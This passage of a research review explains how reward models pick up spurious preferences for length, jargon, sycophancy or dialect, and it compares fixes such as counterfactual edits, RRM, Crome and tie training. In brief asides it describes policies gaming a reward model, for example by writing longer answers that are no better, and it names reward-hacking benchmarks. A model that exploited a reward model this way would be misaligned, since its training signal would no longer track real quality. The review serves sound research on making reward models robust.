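where $\Delta_i$ is the biased version's score minus the base version's, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the biased version and 0 otherwise. The ideal miscalibration rate is 0. The ideal skew rate is whatever rate people themselves show.

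A model can match people's skew rate and still disagree with them about individual pairs. Before treatment, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, and people preferred it in 33.7%. A model with a 60.1% skew rate must disagree with people on at least 26.4% of the pairs. It could disagree on as many as 93.8% if it preferred the longer version only in pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

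This helps explain why fine-tuning halved the average gap between the models' skew and people's, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but reduced average miscalibration by only about a sixth, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes for each bias, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
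| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | 3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | 4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The small gain on length and the small losses on sycophancy and structure could be noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the losses to overcorrection.

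Even the two clear results have limitations. The vagueness questions required expert knowledge, so the three judges were the paper's own authors. GPT-4o also wrote the biased test answers, using the same instructions as for the training answers. Webster and colleagues had found that gender CDA worked best when the test used the same kind of words as the training edits, and this test may overstate how well the method works for a similar reason.

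Treating several biases at once worked about as well. With 500 pairs for each bias, skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, fell by about 0.9%.

Unlike the two texts in a gender swap, the chosen answer and the jargon-filled one differ in more than the bias, because they also differ in whatever made people prefer the chosen answer originally. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the plain rejected answer and gives a bonus of 0.5 points for jargon. The gap between the chosen answer and the jargon-filled version of the rejected one is then 0.5 points, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.47. Removing the bonus widens the gap to 1 point and lowers the loss to 0.31. But the loss falls further, to 0.13, if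 the model penalises jargon by 1 point. It also falls to 0.13 if the model keeps the jargon bonus and gives 1.5 points more credit for the chosen answer's other merits.

So the model could learn several things from the label, and nothing in the loss specifies that jargon should be worth zero. Labeling the plain rejected answer and its jargon-filled version as a tie would specify this, because the two differ only in jargon. Gender swaps avoid the problem differently, because they go in both directions. Here the edits go in only one direction, so the jargon is in the rejected answer in every new pair.

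### Searching for the biases first

He and colleagues tried to automate the choice of which biases to add. They trained a language model, the explainer, to read two answers that a reward model had scored and suggest behaviours that might account for the difference. Another language model tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They then trained the explainer further with DPO, using suggestions that passed both tests as good examples and those that failed as bad ones.

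After this training, between 38% and 48% of the explainer's suggestions passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training.

Using 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method identified six suspected biases: padding, polished and prestigious language, repeating the user's own context, broadening the topic, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of these behaviours are very fine-grained. In one example, the assertive version differs from the original only in replacing "can expect" with "should expect".

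As before, GPT-4o added a bias to the rejected answer, and He and colleagues filtered out cases in which the chosen answer was no longer clearly better. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell below gives accuracy before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, and after fine-tuning on the edited pairs. The first two benchmarks test resistance to biases and reward hacking, and the third tests general ability.

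| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The edited pairs beat ordinary data on both bias benchmarks for all three models. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement, so a study without this comparison would have overstated the effect of the edits. On JudgeBiasBench, the edits accounted for most of the improvement in the first two models. The third model hardly changed on either benchmark.

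Automating the search also meant that language models helped decide which behaviours were spurious. The two-way test shows that a behaviour changes the score, but not whether it should, and it isn't obvious that a well-founded statement of uncertainty should have been counted as spurious.

### Separating length from content

Kim and colleagues address only length bias, and they try to isolate it by asking how the score would change if the same content came in fewer words. They use two kinds of edit. The first changes an answer's length but not its content, by adding or removing filler and repetition. The second changes the content, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong information, while keeping the length the same. They treat two answers as equally long if both fall in the same one of five length bands.

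They began with 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the preferred answer was one to three length bands longer than the other. They drew 50,000 of the remaining 225,358 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote nine or ten versions of each kind for every pair. A classifier then checked whether each edit had preserved what it was supposed to.

The next step was to find the pairs in which length had decided the outcome. Suppose a reward model prefers the 19-word answer about exercise to the 7-word one. Its preference flips if it reverses when the long answer is cut to 7 words, or when the short answer is padded to 19. The flip ratio of the pair is

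$$F = \frac{\text{number of comparisons that flip}}{\text{total number of comparisons}}$$

and Kim and colleagues call the pair length-biased if $F$ is above 0.5. With ten comparisons, six flips would be enough. By this rule, 47.4% of the pairs were length-biased. The figure does not describe preference data in general, because the sample contained only pairs in which the longer answer had won.

Each flip became a training pair in which the shortened answer is labelled as the worse one. The label comes from a small reward model, based on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, rather than from a person. The original annotation favoured the long answer, but the model scored the other answer higher once the lengths matched. If the model judges content badly, the new labels will be bad too.

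The second kind of edit supplies labels that are easier to defend, because an answer should beat a copy of the same length with worse content. If $A$ is the long answer, $A'$ its shortened version, $A''$ its degraded version and $B$ the rival, the labels together imply the ranking

$$A'' < A' = A < B$$

Training on 412,286 such pairs removed most of the length bias. Kim and colleagues tested this on human votes for answers at least two length bands shorter than their rivals. The original reward model agreed with 24.9% of these votes, and the retrained one with 49.3%. Updating only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, left agreement at 24.8%.

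The other results are less encouraging. RewardBench has four categories, and guessing would score 50% in each.

| RewardBench category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.8 | 49.1 |
| Chat Hard | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| Safety | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| Reasoning | 42.0 | 49.5 |
| Average | 48.6 | 50.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without compromising general performance. The average benchmark score rose slightly, but it was no better than guessing to begin with, and afterward every category was within 3 points of guessing. The model lost most of its preference for length, which had perhaps helped it on ordinary chat and hurt it on safety, but it gained little ability to tell good answers from bad ones on this benchmark. Its scores must still carry some information, because policies trained on them improved.

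### Leaving the spurious features alone

The recipes so far all edit a spurious feature that has already been identified. Liu and colleagues instead start from the observation that both answers in ordinary preference data are about the prompt, so a reward model can do well without using the prompt. If the winning answer is longer in 80% of pairs, for example, picking the longer answer gives 80% accuracy.

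More training on the same kind of data may not help, and a simple version of their argument shows why. Let $S$ be how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other, and $A$ the difference in features that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as length or bold type. Suppose the reward model predicts the winner with probability

$$\sigma(\beta_S S + \beta_A A)$$

If $A$ always equals $cS$ in the training data, for some constant $c$, then the expression in brackets is $(\beta_S + c\beta_A)S$. A model based only on quality, with $\beta_S = 1$ and $\beta_A = 0$, then fits exactly as well as one based only on style, with $\beta_S = 0$ and $\beta_A = 1/c$. The correlation in real data is imperfect, but the stronger it is, the harder it is to tell the two models apart from the data.

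RRM breaks the correlation by mixing answers across prompts. For each prompt, it takes the two original answers and adds the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts. It labels each original answer as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and labels any two borrowed answers as a tie, which gives six more. Nobody has to rewrite answers or identify spurious features.

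The eight decisive pairs dilute any pattern in style. Suppose bold type appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones. In the new pairs, half of the winners are chosen answers and half are rejected ones, and the same is true of the losers, so bold type appears in 50% of both. With the original pair included, it appears in 51% of winners and 49% of losers, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 2. The same arithmetic balanced "he" and "she" in sentences about doctors.

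Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, since a reward model rarely scores a tomato sauce recipe above an answer about exercise. So Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs gave 2.4 million in total. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, and lengths were much more balanced in the new data.

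RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard improved most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In another test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to a tenth of the chosen training answers. An ordinary reward model learned to favour the phrase, and RRM was less affected.

The labelling rule assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, which is not always true. If the prompt asks for help with a crime and the rejected answer provides it, a polite refusal taken from another prompt would be better, but the rule still labels the refusal as worse. The new pairs also do little to train a reward model for its usual job, choosing between two answers that are both on topic.

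### Editing the relevant features

Crome keeps a version of the ties and replaces the easy comparisons with harder ones. For each prompt, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five features that should matter, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites the chosen answer to be worse on one of them, or the rejected answer to be better, and changes as little else as possible. These edits change the label, like the edits to film reviews in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, but each alters one named feature. The rewriting cost about $120 for 600,000 answers, or about 0.02 cents each, compared with 65 cents for each film review.

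The ties put two answers under an unrelated prompt. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, two summaries of the themes of a 17th-century comedy appear under a question about the difference between two types of computer cable connection. Neither answers the question, so neither deserves a higher score, whatever its length or style. The training loss has one part for each kind of pair:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{decided pairs}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

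Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores (winner minus loser in decided pairs), and $\lambda$ is the weight on the ties, which Srivastava and colleagues set to 1. The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points in either direction.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on the same 60,000 preference pairs and their augmented versions. The main results are for a pairwise model, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner. The last column shows results on reWordBench, which repeats RewardBench with changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases, odd spacing or added quotation marks.

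| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

RRM improved Safety and harmed Reasoning in the original study but does the reverse here, so only its gain on Chat Hard looks dependable. Crome's advantage is also smaller for reward models that score each answer separately. With these models, it averages 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for RRM, and trails by 3.3 points on Chat Hard.

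The best evidence that Crome reduces length bias comes from 1,105 RewardBench examples in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter (a token is a word or part of one). The ordinary model gets 65.3% right, RRM 68.6% and Crome 83.1%. When the difference is at least 100 tokens, the ordinary model and RRM do slightly worse, while Crome gets 83.2%. None of Crome's edits were meant to change length as a spurious feature, though conciseness was sometimes among the relevant features.

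Accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly when Srivastava and colleagues instead built the edits around five spurious features: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice.

They also compared several ways of making ties. The method most similar to a gender swap is to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions equal. On RewardBench, this beat RRM by 3.3 points, no better than the 3.5-point gain from label-changing edits alone, without ties. Ties under unrelated prompts beat RRM by 5.4 points, and nearly all of the extra benefit came from Chat Hard.

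The order was different on reWordBench, where ties made with unrelated prompts gave the smallest advantage over RRM, 8.1 points, compared with 9.2 for no ties and 9.9 for paraphrases. The largest advantage, 12.5 points, came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. The paper's general claim that every kind of tie improves on having none is therefore too strong, and the best kind depends on the test.

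An earlier version of the paper gives a theoretical reason to edit relevant features. With $k$ relevant features, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ edited pairs, one part of the error in the learned weights grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

Going from a thousand spurious features to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so doubling the number of pairs would compensate. The result assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a relevant feature never changes a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits break the second assumption. They use the ties partly to cancel these side effects, by including edited answers among those that tie under an unrelated prompt.

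### What the recipes took from fairness research

Bharadwaj and colleagues have the closest links to the fairness work. They cite Zhao and colleagues and Zmigrod and colleagues on gender, and Kaushik and colleagues on text classification. Mark Yatskar co-wrote both their paper and the one by Zhao and colleagues. Another co-author, Nitish Joshi, also co-wrote *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, from which Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that general-purpose edits can fail because they are not diverse enough, so it is better to target specific biases. However, targeting jargon does not make the edits more diverse, and the jargon edits all came from one instruction to one language model.

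Kim and colleagues credit Kaushik and colleagues with the idea of using edited copies to counter spurious correlations. Srivastava and colleagues also cite Kaushik and colleagues, for pairs that differ as little as possible, along with work on using counterfactuals to assess fairness and a 2024 paper on generating counterfactual data for "fairer AI". Both groups mainly adopted the label-changing edit rather than the gender swap.

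He et al. build on Bharadwaj et al. and Kim et al. and cite none of the gender papers. Liu et al. do not discuss fairness research as related work either, although their method comes closest to the original purpose of gender swapping, which was to make a feature equally common under both labels.

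## Why can edited pairs remove a bias that more ordinary data cannot?

Kaushik and colleagues and He and colleagues both found that edited examples worked better than an equal amount of ordinary data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. In this model, a spurious feature can keep some weight even after training on unlimited ordinary data, and adding ties reduces that weight.

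### Where the weights settle

The model scores an answer by multiplying each of the answer's features by a weight and adding the results. Training changes the weights but not the features. Some features are relevant and the rest are spurious, meaning that changing them alone would not change anyone's preference.

For each preference pair, let $\Delta$ be the list of feature differences, chosen answer minus rejected answer. The DPO loss is then

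$$-\log \sigma(\beta\, \theta \cdot \Delta)$$

where $\theta$ is how far each weight has moved from its value in the reference model. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference weights are zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the analysis also covers reward models.

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of $\Delta$, with a strength proportional to $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $z = \beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta$ is the predicted gap between the two answers. For small gaps this is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{z}{4}$. The weights settle where the pushes cancel on average, which happens when

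$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta$, and $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix, whose entries are the average products of the differences in each pair of features. It is like a covariance matrix, but without subtracting the means.

Suppose there are only two features, accuracy (relevant) and length (spurious), and $\beta$ is 1. On average, the chosen answer leads by 0.10 in accuracy and 0.08 in length. Both features have a second moment of 1, and their cross moment is 0.5, so the more accurate answer tends to be the longer one. The equation becomes

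$$\theta_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{len}} = 0.20 \qquad\qquad 0.5\,\theta_{\text{acc}} + \theta_{\text{len}} = 0.16$$

The solution has a weight of 0.16 on accuracy and 0.08 on length, although the weight on length should be zero.

### Mean bias and leakage

With two features, the general solution for the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{V_r\,\mu_s - C\,\mu_r}{V_r V_s - C^2}$$

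where $V_r$ and $V_s$ are the second moments of the relevant and spurious features, $C$ is their cross moment, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the mean differences. The numerator contains the two sources of spurious weight that Moya and colleagues identify. The term with $\mu_s$ is mean bias, which arises because chosen answers are longer on average. The term with $C$ is leakage, which arises because length is correlated with accuracy.

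The leakage term has a minus sign, so a positive correlation lowers the weight on length. If chosen and rejected answers had the same average length, the weight in the example would be −0.13. The model would penalise length because longer answers would be chosen less often than their accuracy predicts.

If chosen answers led by 0.05 in length, the two terms would cancel and length would get no weight. Moya and colleagues treat exact cancellation as a coincidence that almost never happens, but it does happen in one important case. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, using a weighted sum of the relevant features alone, and the reward model measures those features without error. Then the chosen answers' lead in length is exactly the lead that length's correlation with accuracy produces, and unlimited ordinary data would be enough to remove the bias.

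So the extra 0.03 in the example needs a cause, such as people who reward length for its own sake or a model that measures accuracy imperfectly.

### What more data changes

The equation contains only averages over the source of the data, so its solution doesn't depend on the number of pairs. With a thousand pairs, the estimated weight on length might be some way from 0.08. With a million, it will be very close to 0.08 rather than to zero. Liu and colleagues' argument relied on a perfect correlation between quality and style, but here more data doesn't remove the bias even though the correlation is only moderate.

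The weight on length may do little harm while length and accuracy stay related in the same way. In the example, the chosen answer's average lead in score is 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0224. If better answers were shorter by 0.08 instead of longer by 0.08, the lead would fall to 0.0096. Training a policy on the scores could weaken the relationship, because the policy could learn to write longer answers that are no better.

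Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of features. They split the model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The other comes from the change in the data and doesn't depend on $n$.

In a simulation with five relevant and five spurious features, increasing the training data from 200 pairs to 50,000 raised accuracy slightly on new pairs of the same kind. On pairs with the spurious features reversed, accuracy levelled off just below chance.

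### What a tie adds

The trainer can also add pairs of answers that are equally accurate but differ in length, and pick the "winner" of each pair by tossing a coin. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. It needs no change to the loss, whereas Crome uses a separate loss term for ties.

The coin toss makes the average difference zero, so the ties add nothing to $\mu$. Their accuracy differences are also zero, so the only entry of $\Sigma$ they add to is the second moment of length. For a tie whose answers differ in length by $\delta$, the loss averaged over the two possible labels is approximately

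$$0.69 + \tfrac{1}{8}(\beta\,\theta_{\text{len}}\,\delta)^2$$

This is a penalty on the squared weight on length, and it doesn't involve the weight on accuracy. Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature only along spurious directions, meaning the loss now rises more steeply as the spurious weight moves away from zero.

If a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the weights settle where

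$$\left(\Sigma + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\right)\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The trainer could raise the second moment of length from 1 to 2 by adding one tie per ordinary pair, with length differences of the usual size, or one tie for every five ordinary pairs, with squared length differences averaging 5. The second line of the example then becomes $0.5\,\theta_{\text{acc}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{len}} = 0.16$, and the weights change as follows.

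| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Average lead | Average lead if length reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.0224 | 0.0096 |
| With ties | 0.183 | 0.034 | 0.0210 | 0.0155 |
| Limit of ever more ties | 0.200 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

The ties cut the weight on length by more than half. The weight on accuracy rises, even though the ties contain no information about accuracy, because the model now relies more on accuracy to predict labels that it had partly predicted from length. The model also performs slightly worse on data like its training data, because length did help predict the labels there.

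The random labels are essential. If the trainer added one tie per ordinary pair, each with a length difference of 1, and always labelled the longer answer as the loser, the same equation would give length a weight of about −1.1, a severe overcorrection. With random labels, the penalty is lowest at a weight of zero, so adding more ties can't push the weight past zero in this example.

The guarantee is weaker with several spurious features, because the proof must also assume that the ties don't strengthen the pull towards spurious features through correlations between features.

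### Tests on neural networks and a language model

Real models don't come with a list of features to reweight, so Moya and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears without one. They generated relevant and spurious features, mixed them using a fixed random network, and trained a small neural network on the output.

They then tested the network on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. After training on ordinary pairs alone, it ranked about 25% of these correctly, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70%. As the theory predicts, ties helped only with larger datasets, because sampling error dominates in small ones.

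The language model experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 choices, each between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Features such as the building's age, lobby size and street number had no effect on quality, but they correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data.

They made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality. In the "informative" ties, a randomly chosen hotel got the most attractive spurious features and the other got the least attractive. In the "non-informative" ties, the spurious features followed whatever small difference in quality remained. Both kinds had random labels and made up 30% of the training data.

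| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, but the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers, so the 9.8-point difference between the models trained on each kind on the reversed test must come from how the ties were built. However, the models trained with non-informative ties also showed more than half of the total gain on that test. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on near-equal pairs have a mild regularising effect of their own.

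The last row is also odd because the model did better when the spurious features' correlation with quality was reversed than when it was removed. A model that had merely stopped using those features should do about equally well in both cases. The better result would make sense if the model had started to count a large lobby against a hotel, but the table isn't enough to tell whether it had.

In a separate set of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half of the data. The first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 points, about half of that gain.

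### Choosing which ties to use

Ties are not equally useful, and some do harm. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out how much each one would change a model that has already been trained on ordinary pairs. If that model scores one answer in the tie higher than the other by $m$, and $d$ is the list of differences in spurious features between the two, then the gradient of the tie's loss is

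$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

The factor $\tanh(m/2)$ is 0 when $m$ is 0, about 0.05 when $m$ is 0.1, and about 0.76 when $m$ is 2. So if the model already scores the two answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing, however different the answers look.

A tie can also increase the model's overall reliance on spurious features. In an invented example, a model gives length and formatting a weight of 0.10 each. Length has a cross moment of 0.8 with accuracy, formatting is unrelated to both, and all three features have a second moment of 1. In one tie, the first answer is 1 unit shorter than the second but has 2 more units of formatting, so the model scores it 0.10 higher.

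Training narrows this gap by lowering the weight on formatting and raising the weight on length. The weight on length changes more because the model can offset much of that change by adjusting its weight on accuracy. If the tie counted heavily enough in training to close the gap, the weights would be about 0.14 for length and 0.07 for formatting. Reliance, which Moya and colleagues measure as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap, would rise from 0.020 to about 0.025.

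Such predictions were tested in a linear model by adding one tie at a time and retraining. They gave the correct direction of the change in reliance for 99.8% of ties, including every tie predicted to increase it.

Calculating these effects for a language model takes a lot of computation, so they also tried picking the ties with the largest gap $m$ in either direction, which requires only running the model on each answer. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the ordinary data, this shortcut is the best possible choice, on average, among methods that use only the gaps.

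They compared the shortcut with choosing ties at random on four tasks. The fourth used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with small blue diamond emojis inserted so that the safe answer usually had more.

| Task | Ties needed with selection | Random ties needed for about the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Hotels (Llama) | 300 | 750 |
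| Emojis (Llama) | 500 | 750 |

With the correlation reversed, Llama reached 92.1% accuracy on hotels and 68.4% on emojis using 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% using 500 random ones. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, also showed gains.

This time the experiment also included a test with the correlation removed, to check whether the model had learned the reverse shortcut. With 500 selected ties, Llama scored 92.9% on that version of the hotel task, close to its 92.1% on the version with the correlation reversed, so there is no sign that it had learned to penalize the spurious features.

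Selecting ties reduces the amount of training, but someone still has to build the whole pool (2,000 ties for each Llama task) before choosing from it. Ties can also lower accuracy on data that keeps the original correlation. With the full pool, that accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emojis, though it didn't fall on hotels.

The figures above come from training the original Llama on ordinary pairs and ties together. Moya and colleagues also tried using the ties to repair a reward model already trained on the ordinary pairs. On hotels with the correlation removed, its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 86.9%. But the average squared gap between answers that should have tied rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas training on both together from the start reduced it to 0.5. The repaired model was more accurate but at least as sensitive to the features it was supposed to ignore.

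### When the theory applies

The equation for the weights holds only when the predicted gaps are small. The approximation behind it is off by less than 0.02 for gaps up to 1, but by as much as 0.12 for gaps up to 2. A confident reward model will often predict gaps larger than 2.

The theory also assumes that training only reweights a fixed set of features, whereas a neural network can learn new ones. The experiments suggest that the general pattern holds even when both assumptions are violated, but they used small models and artificial biases.

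The last assumption is that the two answers in a tie are equally good. Small differences in quality do little harm. In simulations where tied answers differed slightly in the relevant features and much more in the spurious ones, the spurious weights still fell almost as predicted. But RRM forms ties by borrowing two answers from other prompts, and *Selective Tie Learning* points out that such answers generally differ in relevant content too, so the theory doesn't cover them.

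Someone also has to judge that the answers are equal. In an online discussion of the work, one reader asked what happens when that judge is fallible. Suppose people label the training data by what looks good at a glance. A more careful judge might supply ties between answers that look equally good on close inspection, but would still share some of the labellers' blind spots. One of the authors agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. It can still reduce the weight the model gives to whatever looks good only at a glance. The author said the method is meant for models that learn the wrong lesson from sound labels, and considers unsound labels a separate problem.

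In the two-feature example, suppose the careful judge counts a unit of length as worth 0.2 units of accuracy. Whenever this judge calls two answers of different lengths equal, the longer one is slightly less accurate. Training on these ties pulls the model towards scoring the two answers equally, which it does when the ratio of its length weight to its accuracy weight is 0.2. The ties would still help, since the model trained on ordinary pairs had a ratio of 0.5, but adding more would only bring the ratio closer to 0.2, the judge's own bias.

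## Do reward models treat demographic groups differently, and does swapping group terms help?

Ties that differ only in the size of a hotel lobby are easy to build. Whether the same is true for gender and race depends on how the group appears in the text, as these invented examples show.

| Where the group appears | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | "I'm a woman. Can my landlord keep my deposit?" | "I'm a man. Can my landlord keep my deposit?" |
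| In the answer | "I am a woman. Ask him for a list of deductions." | "I am a man. Ask him for a list of deductions." |
| In the dialect | "He is keeping my deposit." | "He keeping my deposit." |

The first two rows need only a word swap, but the third has no group word to swap. Its second version instead leaves out "is", which is normal grammar in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak.

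Researchers have found that reward models treat groups differently in all three cases, but the direction of the bias varies, and some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### When the text names the group

For groups named in the prompt, Demir and colleagues found that one reward model scored identical answers higher under the white version of a prompt than under the black version in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male version than under the female version in 73.8%. This bonus does no harm if every answer to the prompt gets it, but it matters when it changes which answer scores highest.

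Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, avoided this complication by leaving the prompt unchanged and putting short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of the replies. They trained reward models on several sets of preference pairs, including posts from Reddit advice forums, for which the reply with more upvotes counts as the better one. Each model reads the prompt and both replies together and predicts which reply is better.

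One test compared two copies of the same reply, each with a different statement in front, so an unbiased model would choose each copy half the time. These are the results for a model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum.

| Statement before one copy | Statement before the other | How often the model chose the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% |
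| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |
| "I am hispanic." | "I am white." | 73.4% |

The first two rows are not true counterfactual pairs for gender, because one copy has an extra sentence. Since "I am a man" also beats a reply with no such statement, much of the 98.8% may come from a preference for replies that mention the writer at all. The last three rows change only the group.

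These percentages count every difference in score, however small, so a tiny bonus could produce a figure of 90%. A second test shows that the bonus was large enough to change which reply the model preferred. Without any statements, the model picked the better of two different replies 79% of the time. Putting "I am a woman" before the worse reply and nothing before the better one lowered this to 61%. With "I am a man" before the better reply and "I am a woman" before the worse one, accuracy fell by 9 points. When both replies began with "I am a woman", accuracy hardly changed.

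The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit forums consistently favoured "woman", and usually favoured "black" over "hispanic" and "hispanic" over "white". Models trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written replies preferred replies with no statement and tended to favour "white" over "black". The pretrained models had different preferences before this training and similar ones afterwards, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the preference data.

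To reduce this bias, they added three copies of every training pair, each with the original label and a randomly drawn pair of statements. Because the statements were random, they carried no information about which reply was better, whichever way the original bias went. A trainer might reasonably have guessed that the models favoured men and white people, but edits that pushed only against that presumed bias, in one direction like the jargon edits of Bharadwaj and colleagues, would have made the Reddit models worse.

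After this training, the model had almost no preference between "woman" and "man". The statements also affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on unedited replies stayed about the same. But the model now scored replies without a statement clearly higher. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the model having learned to recognise unnecessary information, though by their own measure an unbiased model would have no such preference.

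Some of the benefit carried over to statements that were not in the training data. A model trained with the race statements was less affected by the gender statements than an untreated model, though more affected than one trained on the gender statements. Webster and colleagues found a similar partial carryover with names. But every statement here had the form "I am ...", so the result is weak evidence about how a model would treat a reply that begins "When I was pregnant".

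### When only the dialect shows the group

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). They took 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench and translated the prompts and answers into AAL, using ten rules that change grammar and ten that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

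All 17 models were less accurate on the translated examples, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model correctly scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234" when the text was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when it was in AAL.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with moderate to large standardised differences (Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03). This was true even when the prompt was in AAL, so these reward models would train a policy to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some users may want that. In a study Mire and colleagues cite, AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

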